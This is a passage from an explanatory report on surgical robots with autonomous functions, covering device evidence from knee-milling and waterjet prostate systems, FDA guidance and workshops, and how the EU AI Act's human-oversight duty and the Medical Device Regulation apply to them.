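The surgeon then starts the robot, which mills both bones while water cools them. According to the company's summary in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), the controls include a control pendant with a stop button that latches when pressed. The robot therefore keeps milling unless somebody intervenes, whereas a button that the surgeon had to hold down would stop the cutter when released. *Advanced surgical tool* also describes a movement-protection program that automatically suspends the operation and sounds an alarm. If the bone has shifted, the team uses two markers in the bone to restore the registration.

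During the milling, the surgeon has to watch the robot and either hold ligaments and other soft tissue out of its way or stop it, because it cannot distinguish between types of tissue and cuts whatever lies in its path. Although the surgeon approved the plan, the team in Singapore also needed an employee of the manufacturer, Think Surgical, in the room to help control the robot and fix technical errors.

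The robot is not allowed to change the size, position or angle of the cuts. The surgeon could not revise the plan during the operation either. If the knee lay outside the cutter's reach or something else did not fit, the surgeon had to abandon the robot and finish by hand. Liow and colleagues did this in 10% of their patients and cite a rate of 22% at another hospital. In Frankfurt, surgeons switched to manual surgery in five of the first 100 Robodoc knee replacements, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

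Abandoning the robot's plan can harm the patient. Liow and colleagues report that up to 3.2% of their patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. In one patient, part of the implant sat too far to the side, and surgeons had to replace it 20 months later. A stop button protects a patient only if the surgeon can safely complete the operation from where the robot stopped. Newer robots ease this problem. In the resident-rotation study, the surgeon could approve a plan revised during the operation and have the robot follow it, rather than only continue with the original plan or stop.

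When the robot does finish, it follows the plan closely. In *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues, 2021), three surgeons each planned and cut ten artificial knees with the TSolution One. No cut was off by as much as 3 millimetres or 3 degrees, although the thigh-bone cuts were consistently about 1.6 millimetres too high. The least experienced surgeon, who did not yet replace knees independently, did about as well as the most experienced. The small differences in their results probably came from registration, the step the surgeons did by hand.

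Alignment was less accurate in patients than on artificial knees. Think Surgical ran a trial for the FDA with 115 patients at six US sites and no control group. Three months after surgery, 15 of them (13%) had a leg alignment more than 3 degrees off the plan. The company compared this with a rate of 32% in published reports on manual surgery. Since the robot's error was under 3 degrees on every artificial knee, milling errors probably don't explain all 15 cases. After the robot finishes, the surgeon still has to cement the implant and balance the ligaments, and either step can affect the alignment.

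No patient had any of the seven complications used as the trial's safety measure. Three needed treatment under anaesthesia for a stiff joint, and in one patient the team left two marker tacks behind, without apparent harm. A comparison with old reports is weak evidence that the robot does better than surgeons, because the patients and surgeons may have differed. Better alignment may not matter much to patients. Liow and colleagues found fewer misaligned legs after robotic surgery, but most studies they reviewed found no significant difference in how well the knee worked.

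### Cutting a prostate with water

The AquaBeam treats benign enlargement of the prostate, which can block the flow of urine. Unlike bone, the prostate is soft, so the surgeon plans during the operation, using live images rather than an earlier scan.

According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017), the surgeon inserts a handpiece with a nozzle and a small camera through the urethra, and an ultrasound probe through the rectum. Arms attached to the bed hold both in place. On the ultrasound picture, the surgeon identifies landmarks such as the bladder neck and the outer capsule of the prostate, then sets the angles and depth of the cut. The planning unit sends these settings to the console. On a recent version of the machine, the surgeon authorises treatment by pressing a "+" button on the motor unit, and a foot pedal starts the jet.

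Motors then move the nozzle along the planned contour while the surgeon watches on ultrasound. The surgeon can adjust the water pressure or stop the jet. The robot doesn't redraw the contour by itself, but if tissue remains, the surgeon may start another pass. The latest AquaBeam, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June, uses the same technology as before, and users still set the parameters before the operation.

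When the FDA authorised the AquaBeam through the De Novo route, it required makers of this type of device to train physicians in how to override or stop the cutting. Procept's course includes a planning simulator, practice on cadavers or similar models, and supervised operations until the surgeon is proficient.

The main evidence came from WATER, a trial that Procept designed and ran. It randomly assigned 181 men with moderate to severe symptoms, in a planned 2:1 ratio, to the waterjet or to TURP, the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes the tissue by hand through the urethra. Neither the men nor the staff who saw them after discharge knew which operation each man had received.

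| Outcome | Waterjet (116 men) | TURP (65 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of procedure | 33 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average time spent removing tissue | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Symptom score before surgery and after 6 months (lower is better) | 22.9, then 5.9 | 22.2, then 6.8 |
| Men with a complication in the trial's main safety measure, within 3 months | 29 (25.0%) | 26 (40.0%) |
| Persistent retrograde ejaculation, among sexually active men | 8 (11.3%) | 16 (36.4%) |
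| Men with complications that needed a procedure under general anaesthesia | 3 (2.6%) | 3 (4.6%) |

The waterjet relieved symptoms about as well as TURP, and the small difference in its favour could have been due to chance. It was safer mainly because fewer men had retrograde ejaculation, in which semen flows back into the bladder. One likely reason is that surgeons can set the jet to avoid a zone around the verumontanum, a small mound in the urethra beside the ejaculatory ducts. Serious complications were too rare to compare. One man in the waterjet group needed a blood transfusion and one had a serious heart-rhythm disturbance, and neither happened after TURP.

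The times in the table are more relevant to approval than the symptom scores. Both operations took about half an hour, but a surgeon doing TURP spent most of it cutting and could reconsider with every stroke. With the waterjet, the surgeon made almost all the decisions before the cut and then had only about four minutes to notice a mistake and stop. WATER shows that trained surgeons could make plans good enough to match hand surgery in men with prostates of 30 to 80 grams. It tested the plans and the jet together, so it can't show how much of the result came from the quality of the plans and how much from the precision of the jet.

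With the Hydros, the surgeon no longer has to plan the treatment from scratch. According to the FDA (2024) clearance file, an optional AI feature outlines the capsule of the prostate and places four landmarks along its length, including the points where treatment starts and ends. The surgeon can move the landmarks before authorising the plan. The surgeon can authorise it only on their own monitor, not on the second screen that support staff can use, so nobody else can easily approve the plan by accident.

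Surgeons must look for the bladder neck when they place the landmarks themselves, but they may only glance at the image when correcting a plan that already has them. With the Hydros, surgeons also can no longer rotate the protected zone around the verumontanum, although they can still change its length. This may prevent mistakes in most men, but it could be a nuisance in a man with unusual anatomy. Procept's clearance file lists bench, simulated-use and cadaver tests for the new system, but no new trial in patients.

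### Why a fixed plan suits bone better than bowel

A surgeon can safely approve a whole plan in advance only if the body will stay as the plan assumes. Bone nearly meets this condition because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, a frame can hold it still, and removing one layer does not move the next.

The prostate is less suited to this approach, but the way the AquaBeam is used helps compensate. The surgeon plans the cut on a current image of the gland, minutes before the jet starts, and the jet finishes before much can change. The surgeon can also plan cautiously, because a man with benign enlargement can do well with some of the tissue left behind, and a further pass is possible. Cancer surgery doesn't allow the same leeway, and the FDA's 2017 authorisation excluded men with diagnosed or suspected prostate cancer.

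Neither approach would work for most operations in the abdomen, because the bowel and other soft tissue keep moving and would soon no longer match a plan approved at the start. The robot would have to stop every few moments for a new approval or change the plan by itself, as experimental soft-tissue robots do. The ARTAS iX can follow a moving patient because its targets are visible on the scalp and harvesting one hardly disturbs the others.

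### A camera that moves by itself

In keyhole surgery of the abdomen, cleared AI has so far done smaller jobs. An assistant usually holds the laparoscope, a thin tube with a camera that lets the surgeon see inside. The Maestro, from the French company Moon Surgical, has two motorised arms that can hold the laparoscope and other instruments. The surgeon moves an instrument by hand, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go.

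In March 2025, the FDA cleared ScoPilot, an optional function of the Maestro. Software trained on surgical video finds the instrument tips in the camera picture. On the surgeon's command, the arm moves the laparoscope to follow the instrument the surgeon has chosen. In her talk, Agler cited the Maestro as an example of autonomy because it moves the camera without further instructions. She also mentioned a Covidien program that recognises instruments in a similar way but only marks on the screen where one has left the view.

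The surgeon chooses the instrument, and their hand movements then guide the camera from moment to moment, so there is no plan to approve. This works in moving tissue because the software doesn't have to predict where the tissue will be. A camera error would also do less damage than a bad cut, although losing the view while an instrument is near an artery could still be dangerous.

The FDA (2025) file for ScoPilot lists several safeguards, including limits on speed and force and brakes that lock the arm after a fault. Moon tested the software on videos it had not used for training, which included unfamiliar brands of instrument, and tested the system on cadavers. Moon based its case for substantial equivalence partly on Autolap, an older camera holder that also follows instruments. In the comparison table, Moon acknowledged that it knew little about how Autolap handles faults but still listed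 the two as substantially equivalent on that point. The official indications for use describe the Maestro only as holding and positioning laparoscopes and instruments. They don't mention AI or autonomy, so a hospital that read nothing else would not learn that the system can steer the camera on its own.

The cleared software was "fixed and static", meaning it did not keep learning in the operating room. In June 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted a predetermined change control plan that lets Moon update the software without a new application each time. Under such a plan, the agency approves specified future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, much as a surgeon approves a robot's planned cuts.

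Moon's plan covers two changes. The company may retrain the software on new data to recognise the existing types of instrument more accurately and in more brands. It may also train the software to recognise cautery hooks, which burn through tissue. Each new version must pass the same kinds of test as the original. Moon needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use.

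Moon's chief strategy officer described the plan more broadly in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*, saying that it allowed the company "to continuously expand what ScoPilot can do". Recognising more instruments fits that description, but the plan does not let Moon give the camera arm a new function, let alone have it perform surgery.

Surgeons do not have to approve the updates. Moon must send them a release note and a new manual, and one of its employees installs the software. That is probably enough for a camera that follows the surgeon's hand, since a surgeon will quickly see if it behaves differently and can move it manually. It would be less adequate for AI that drafts surgical plans, like the AI in the Hydros. A retrained version might place the landmarks slightly differently, and a surgeon who trusted the old drafts could approve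 the new ones without noticing.

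## The FDA's rules for surgical robots, and the gap for autonomous ones

The FDA made a separate decision to authorise each robot that cuts, drills or harvests on its own, usually by comparing it with an older device. In September 2026 the agency published draft guidance on the evidence it wants for surgical robots in general. The draft covers robots that a surgeon controls or supervises, and the agency has no equivalent guidance for robots that would operate without a surgeon.

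### What the draft asks for

Surgeons in the United States have used robots since at least 1992, when a team in Sacramento, California, used one in a hip replacement. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by the insurer Medmarc, describes the FDA's draft guidance as apparently the first formal guidance on these machines from the agency's device centre. The FDA had already listed the topic in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

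Until then, manufacturers had to infer the agency's expectations from its decisions on other companies' robots, which were not always clear. An agenda from the Society of Robotic Surgery, SRS (2024), lists questions for FDA staff, including what the agency meant by a "premarket clinical performance validation test" in a recent De Novo decision, and what it had learned from the training programmes such decisions had required.

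According to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026), the 50-page draft sets out criteria for system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

Many of these criteria concern how faithfully a robot carries out the surgeon's movements. In a da Vinci operation, the surgeon watches video of the inside of the body and moves hand controls, and the instruments copy the movements. Latency is the delay in relaying the video and the movements. If it is long, the surgeon sees where the instrument was a moment ago and may push too far before noticing. A stable arm doesn't shake or drift. Tests of position control compare where the instrument tip goes with where the surgeon sent it. A software fault, a lost wireless signal or an intruder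 in the hospital's network could keep the instrument from following the surgeon's movements.

Engineers can measure most of a surgical robot's performance on a bench, including delay and drift, because the surgeon decides where to cut. A robot that chose its own cuts would also have to choose them well, which measurements of delay and drift can't show.

Training and labelling prepare the surgeon, and manufacturers can check both through human factors testing, in which they watch surgeons and nurses use a device in realistic conditions. For example, if an arm stops with an instrument inside the patient, the team has to remove the instrument and continue by hand. Manufacturers can test whether people who have taken the course and read the instructions are able to do this.

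The criteria for clinical data could change practice the most, because the FDA files for most of the level 1 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed contained no clinical data. A bench test can show that an instrument stays within a millimetre of its target, but not whether patients recover better.

Even the final guidance will not bind manufacturers. It will describe the FDA's current thinking, and a company may meet the legal requirements in another way, though few will want to disagree with the reviewers who decide on their applications.

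### Where the draft stops

The draft applies to devices under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. According to Medmarc, it describes these devices as software-controlled, teleoperated systems. It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates remotely, although it says some of its advice may be relevant to them. It also excludes some robotic catheters.

A surgeon who supervises a robot is on the loop, so the draft doesn't assume that a person approves every movement. That makes the limits of its scope unclear. The TSolution One seems to fall within the scope because a surgeon supervises it as it mills a knee, but outside it because the robot cuts by itself and nobody teleoperates it. The maker of such a machine would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on either reading.

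In local teleoperation, the surgeon's console is in the same operating room as the robot's arms. In remote teleoperation, it is somewhere else, anywhere from next door to another country. The FDA groups remote robots with autonomous ones, even though a remote surgeon still controls the instruments. In both cases, there may be nobody at the operating table who can take over by hand. A remote robot also needs some autonomy. If the connection fails, it has to hold still, withdraw or finish the movement, and its designers have to choose which in advance.

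### What companies and patient groups want changed

Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the draft guidance's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Struck (2026) reported in *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device...* that the device makers' association AdvaMed wanted the draft to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, and that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association also asked for a more risk-based approach and for clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training.

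Their request for a risk-based approach is reasonable, because an arm that holds a camera needs less evidence than one that cuts bowel. They are also right that conflicting guidance documents cost money without making patients safer. Their case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is weaker, because an intruder who interferes with a moving instrument could injure someone within seconds.

The FDA's answer on simulation may matter most for autonomous robots. A developer can simulate an operation thousands of times, including cases of rare anatomy or sudden bleeding that nobody could arrange in a patient. But the results are reliable only if the simulated tissue behaves like real tissue, and soft tissue is difficult to simulate. If the FDA accepts simulation for surgeon-controlled robots, it will still have to decide how much to trust simulation for robots whose software makes the decisions.

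### The December workshop

On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers, patients and the public to describe their experience with such devices and offer ideas to help the agency weigh the benefits against the risks. Medmarc reported that the planned questions covered terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for products still in development.

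If the FDA still needs to discuss terminology, it has probably not settled what counts as an autonomous surgical robot, let alone what a surgeon should have to approve before one acts.

RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. It also quotes a remark that "developments in multiple fields" have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The agency thus has long experience with robots, but almost all of it is with machines that surgeons steer.

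The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finishing its guidance on robotically-assisted surgical devices, finishing another on AI-enabled devices and drafting one on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The generative AI guidance is the only new draft on the list, so guidance on autonomous surgical robots is unlikely before late 2027. A company that wants to sell such a robot sooner will have to work out the requirements with the agency case by case.

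### How an autonomous robot could reach patients now

No FDA rule prevents a company from applying to sell an autonomous surgical robot, but the existing routes to market fit such a machine poorly. Suppose a company has built a robot that removes gallbladders under a surgeon's supervision and wants to test it on patients.

The company would normally start by asking the FDA for advice through a pre-submission. The agency aims to give written feedback within 70 days, according to Agler, who used an August talk to urge developers of autonomous devices to contact the agency early. A company that is unsure whether its study poses a significant risk can ask the FDA to decide, which takes 90 days. A study of a robot that cuts near the bile duct almost certainly poses one, so the company would need an investigational device exemption before enrolling its first patient. The FDA would expect bench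 and animal results before granting the exemption.

The route to market would then depend on how the agency classified the robot. For 510(k) clearance, the company would need a predicate with the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the predicate were a surgeon-controlled robot for gallbladder removal, replacing the surgeon's judgement with software would raise the new question of whether the software picks the right duct.

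The FDA could grant De Novo classification if it thought special controls, such as required tests and training, could reduce the risk enough. Otherwise the robot would belong in class III and need premarket approval. This is probably why Agler warns that a class II device may move to premarket approval when its maker adds autonomy. The move would matter to patients because the company would almost certainly have to run a clinical trial.

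According to a white paper by the surgeons' society, SAGES (2025), a more basic problem is that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions, not for machines that combine hardware with AI. A software update could let a robot attempt a new step of an operation, whereas a surgical stapler's function stays the same. A predetermined change control plan, like the one for the Maestro's camera software, only partly solves this, because the company has to specify each change beforehand.

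The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program helps developers of devices that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Its benefits include timely communication with the agency, access to senior managers, flexible trial designs and priority review. A robot that treated strokes might qualify. One for routine gallbladder removal might instead enter the Safer Technologies Program, which covers less serious conditions. Neither programme lowers the legal standard of evidence.

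The FDA also treats devices on the US military's priority list as if they had breakthrough status. Military doctors sometimes treat casualties far from any specialist, and Agler mentions that AI-guided devices and remote surgery could help at forward operating bases. Military demand could therefore bring an autonomous surgical robot to the FDA earlier than demand from ordinary hospitals would.

### What can go wrong

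In her talk, Agler listed six risks of autonomous devices in general and six kinds of test that could help reduce them: human factors testing, bench tests of performance, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. She did not match the tests to the risks. The examples and pairings below are illustrations for the gallbladder robot.

| Risk on Agler's list | What it could mean in a gallbladder operation | Tests that might reveal it |
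|---|---|---|
| The machine executes an error before the user can interrupt | The robot cuts the wrong duct while the surgeon reaches for the stop button | Bench tests of stopping, human factors testing |
| Patient harm | Bleeding that the robot cannot control | Animal and clinical studies |
| Automation rejection | The surgeon keeps stopping a robot that is working well | Human factors testing |
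| Failure to adapt | The robot treats an unusual artery as normal anatomy | Algorithm validation on rare cases, animal studies |
| Automation bias | The surgeon doubts the robot's choice but lets it continue | Human factors testing with deliberate errors |
| Loss of situational awareness | The surgeon takes over without knowing which vessels the robot has clipped | Human factors testing of handovers |

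Automation rejection, automation bias and loss of awareness all concern the surgeon's behaviour, so a company that tested only the robot would miss them. Frequent warnings may reduce bias by keeping a surgeon from trusting the robot too much, but they may also increase rejection by leading the surgeon to interrupt the robot when it is right.

Agler also lists benefits of autonomous devices, which may perform tasks more consistently, make fewer errors under stress, bring procedures to places without specialists, free clinicians for other work and reduce their mental and physical strain. But a surgeon who leaves most of an operation to the robot will be less tired and also know less about how the operation is going when the robot needs help. Agler notes that self-adjusting ventilators could let caregivers manage more patients in a pandemic. If hospitals used surgical robots in the same way,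 one surgeon might have to watch several operations, with less attention for each.

If the FDA accepts supervision as a safeguard, it should ask for evidence that surgeons can supervise effectively. A company could test this by putting faults into simulated operations and recording how many surgeons notice them and how long those surgeons take to stop the robot.

### How far a tool travels before it stops

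Stopping time matters because a tool keeps moving while the surgeon reacts. At a constant speed, the distance it covers is:

distance = speed × time before it stops

If a surgeon needs one second after an error becomes visible to notice it, decide to intervene and press the stop button, a cutting tool moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 10 millimetres in that time, even if the robot then stops immediately. If the nearest duct is 5 millimetres away, the tool reaches it in half a second, before the surgeon can stop it.

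| Assumed time before the tool stops | At 2 mm per second | At 10 mm per second | At 50 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds: the surgeon expects a signal and has a finger on the button | 0.5 mm | 2.5 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 1 second: the surgeon has to recognise the problem and decide | 2 mm | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 3 seconds: the surgeon's attention has wandered | 6 mm | 30 mm | 150 mm |

The speeds are assumptions and do not describe any particular robot. A real machine would also take time to respond and brake. If its controls took a tenth of a second to respond, a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel another millimetre. Braking at 100 millimetres per second squared would add half a millimetre, since braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A remote surgeon must also wait for the picture to arrive and for the stop command to travel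 back. A total delay of 0.2 seconds would add 2 millimetres.

The same formula gives a speed limit. If the tool is 3 millimetres from a duct and the surgeon needs one second, it should move no faster than 3 millimetres per second. A robot could move quickly in open space and slow down near delicate structures, but it would have to recognise them first, and if it misidentifies a duct, it may slow down in the wrong place.

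Automatic safeguards can react much faster than people. If a sensor stopped a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second within a hundredth of a second, the tool would travel no more than 0.1 millimetres. But it would respond only to conditions its designers anticipated, such as too much force or movement outside a permitted zone.

The calculation is about slips, in which the tool visibly goes where it shouldn't, and is less useful for wrong decisions. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon normally cuts the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the common bile duct. A robot that mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct could move towards it smoothly and slowly, and the surgeon might see nothing wrong until after the cut. A better safeguard against this kind of mistake would be for the robot to stop before each irreversible act and wait for approval, so that the surgeon could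 take as long as necessary to check the anatomy. Stopping would lengthen the operation and would be dangerous during heavy bleeding, so a manufacturer would have to decide which acts need a pause.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 deals with some of the same problems in devices that use generative AI. Few authorised surgical robots use AI that learns from data, so the paper has little direct bearing on them. It would matter more for a future robot whose planning software was built on a general-purpose AI model.

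The paper's possible risk scheme grades a function by its autonomy and by the harm that a wrong output could cause. To illustrate autonomy, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts software that estimates a person's risk of a future heart problem, without directing any action, with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. The gallbladder robot would be graded as supervised, one step below full autonomy, and its mistakes would have severe consequences.

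Lenz compares the scheme to an international standard for medical devices that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. For a surgical robot, the probability of harm depends on whether the oversight works. A surgeon watching a tool that moves at 50 millimetres per second may have no more control than if the robot were fully autonomous. In that case, a regulator who placed the robot on the supervised step because a surgeon was in the room would underestimate the risk.

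The paper also covers AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether they need additional evaluation or oversight because they act over many steps, use outside tools and give people fewer opportunities to review what they do. An operation is a long series of steps, and each one changes the tissue for the next. A surgeon's approval at the start would hardly cover the twentieth step if the robot had revised its plan several times by then.

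Under the competency-based approach, developers of agents might have to show that their systems can plan and carry out multi-step tasks safely. The later check on real cases could use "shadow deployment", in which a device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. A surgical robot could propose each next step while a surgeon operated, and the company could compare its proposals with what the surgeon did. This would be a safe way to find bad proposals. But the robot would only encounter tissue that a competent surgeon had prepared, so the comparison could not show how it would handle the results of its own mistakes.

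The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance would be sensible for a surgical robot, since monitoring detects a bad cut only after it has harmed the patient.

US law already exempts some software that gives health professionals recommendations from device regulation, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The software must also meet other conditions, including that it doesn't process medical images. Software that processes video during an operation would therefore be a device, even if the surgeon could easily check it. Arnold & Porter sees similar ideas about independent review in the discussion paper, although the paper doesn't change existing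 policy.

None of the proposals in the FDA's paper is agency policy, and the paper sets no standard of evidence for future applications. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) describes the paper as "a framework for dialogue". In its announcement, the FDA linked the effort to the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market faster. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the generative AI guidance on the FDA's priority list will show more clearly which proposals the agency means to pursue.

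### Who could require a surgeon's approval

Even with new guidance, the FDA could not simply order surgeons to approve every cut, because medical practice is mostly a matter for the states. Federal law also bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient, even for a purpose the manufacturer may not advertise.

The FDA has limited power over how surgeons use robots. In February 2019, it warned doctors and patients about using surgical robots to prevent or treat cancer, but surgeons remained free to do so. It later updated the warning because surgeons were still using robots for these purposes, although it had not authorised any robot specifically for either.

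Some lawyers thought that even the warning went too far. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* argued that many factors besides the robot affect patients' long-term outcomes, and that the FDA doesn't judge manual surgical tools this way. The argument has some force for a robot that copies the surgeon's hands. It would be much weaker for one that decided how much tissue to remove around a tumour, because that decision could affect whether the cancer came back.

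The FDA has more control over the product itself. It can limit a robot's authorisation to use under a surgeon's supervision, which stops the manufacturer from marketing it for unattended use. It can require instructions, warnings and a training programme, and it can make its authorisation depend on the design. On Procept's Hydros, for instance, a treatment plan can be authorised only from the surgeon's own monitor. A robot could likewise be designed not to clip a duct until someone confirmed the choice at the console.

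A built-in confirmation is harder to ignore than a sentence in the manual, but it can't make the surgeon look carefully before pressing the button. Restricting sales to licensed practitioners also doesn't ensure that a particular practitioner is competent with the robot. State boards and hospitals are responsible for overseeing surgeons' care and competence.

Suppose a surgeon approves a plan for a knee replacement, starts the robot and leaves the room, although the instructions say to stay. The FDA could examine whether the manufacturer had encouraged this or whether the design made it too easy, but it generally could not discipline the surgeon. The state licensing board could do that, and the hospital could withdraw the surgeon's permission to use the robot. A hospital can also set a stricter rule than the instructions do, such as requiring a second surgeon to confirm the plan.

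States set their own rules, so one might require a licensed surgeon in the operating room while another might let the surgeon supervise the same robot from elsewhere. A state could also relax its licensing laws for an experiment, as Utah did for prescription renewals, but it could not waive the federal requirements for the device. A robot could operate without any surgeon in charge only if the FDA had authorised it for that use, the state allowed it and a hospital was willing to take responsibility for it.

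## European law: the duty of human oversight and the device rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI, but it won't apply to medical devices, including surgical robots, until 2 August 2028. Until then, Europe's main control on autonomous surgical robots is the Medical Device Regulation, which sorts devices by risk and sets the evidence that manufacturers must produce.

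A hypothetical robot that closes surgical incisions illustrates how the two laws apply together. Its camera maps the edges of the incision, and software trained on surgical images plans where each stitch should go. The surgeon accepts the plan and starts the robot. While the robot sews, sensors measure the tension in the thread and the blood flow in the skin, and the robot adjusts the remaining stitches without further human approval.

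### How the robot becomes high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6, AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if one of the EU laws listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess the product.

The Medical Device Regulation is on that list. It has four classes of device, which the European Commission (2025) describes as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but devices in class IIa or higher need an outside assessment. A robot that sews tissue would be in at least class IIa.

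The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, clarified what a safety component is. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The wound robot's planning software clearly counts, since a bad plan could leave a wound that reopens. It is less clear whether the AI in a camera holder like the Maestro counts, because it is mostly a convenience. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the Commission's guidance as covering realistic failures as well as the stated purpose. On that reading, the camera holder's AI would probably be high-risk too, since the surgeon could lose the view at a critical moment.

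The Act applies only to AI. A robot that mills bone from a fixed file of instructions may contain no AI as the Act defines it. Its maker would then have no duties under Article 14, although the surgeon watching the cutter would have the same trouble stopping it in time.

In Europe, the manufacturer of a surgical robot hires a *notified body*, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated, to assess the device. No European agency authorises surgical robots as the FDA does in the United States. Under the omnibus, the notified body checks that the robot meets the AI requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment. Bodies that already assess medical devices may make these checks if the authorities have confirmed their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

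### When a robot belongs in the highest class

A manufacturer determines its device's class from the device's intended purpose, using the rules in Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. Software that drives a device takes the device's class. The manufacturer must also justify the classification in the technical file, according to *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021) by the MDCG, a group of national authorities.

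Under Rule 6, most instruments that enter the body through surgery and stay there for less than an hour are in class IIa, but those made specifically for direct contact with the heart, the major vessels or the brain and spinal cord are in class III. Under Rule 9, a powered treatment device that delivers energy in a potentially hazardous way is in class IIb. On these rules alone, a robot that sews skin would be in class IIa or IIb.

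Rule 22 could move an autonomous surgical robot to class III. The rule covers powered treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". It gives as examples automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which measure the effect of each action and use the result to select the next. The testing organisation BSI marks the rule as new in the regulation. Some devices certified under the older law can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, so Rule 22 does not yet apply to every device in use.

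The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that many autonomous systems contain closed control loops. A closed loop alone does not bring a device under Rule 22, which also requires a diagnostic function. A knee-milling robot measures the position of its cutter, not the patient's health. The wound robot measures blood flow in the skin and changes the treatment in response, which is much closer to diagnosis.

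If the maker removed the blood-flow sensor and kept only the camera, it could argue for a lower risk class. This incentive is perverse because the sensor makes the robot safer. The general duty to reduce risk discourages removing it, but a maker might still find the lower class attractive. The maker could make a similar argument if the robot needed the surgeon's approval before changing a stitch, because the surgeon would then be managing the patient. That incentive is good because it encourages makers to keep a person involved in the robot's decisions.

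A device's class affects what clinical evidence its manufacturer must provide and how closely the notified body reviews it. Under Article 61 of the regulation, the manufacturer of a class III device must normally run a clinical investigation, with exceptions mainly for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. The notified body examines the technical file of every class III device, but only a sample of the files for devices in classes IIa and IIb. The maker of the wound robot would probably have to compare it with hand stitching and count infections and reopened wounds. Such a trial would test the robot and the surgeon together, so good results would not show whether the surgeon's supervision, the subject of Article 14, had contributed anything.

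### Article 14, clause by clause

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Surgeons may well start the wound robot and turn away to dictate their notes, so its maker would have to plan for that.

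Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The maker can build safeguards into the machine where this is technically feasible, specify safeguards for the user to put in place, or both. For the wound robot, the maker would build in a stop button, and the hospital would enforce a rule that the surgeon stays at the table.

Paragraph 4 lists what the maker must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how each point applies to the imaginary robot.

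| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the wound robot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | The surgeon knows that nobody has tested it on skin damaged by radiotherapy, and can see thread tension and blood flow during sewing |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily | Training includes plausible stitch plans that are wrong |
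| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The surgeon can tell whether a highlighted stitch means thin tissue or a poor camera image |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can move a planned stitch, sew by hand or take stitches out |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The arm stops without tearing the tissue that the needle has entered |

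Point (d) gives legal force to much of what the 2019 expert group called human-in-command. It also shows why closing skin would be a sensible early job for an autonomous robot. A surgeon can cut out a bad stitch and sew again, but can't undo the cutting of a bile duct.

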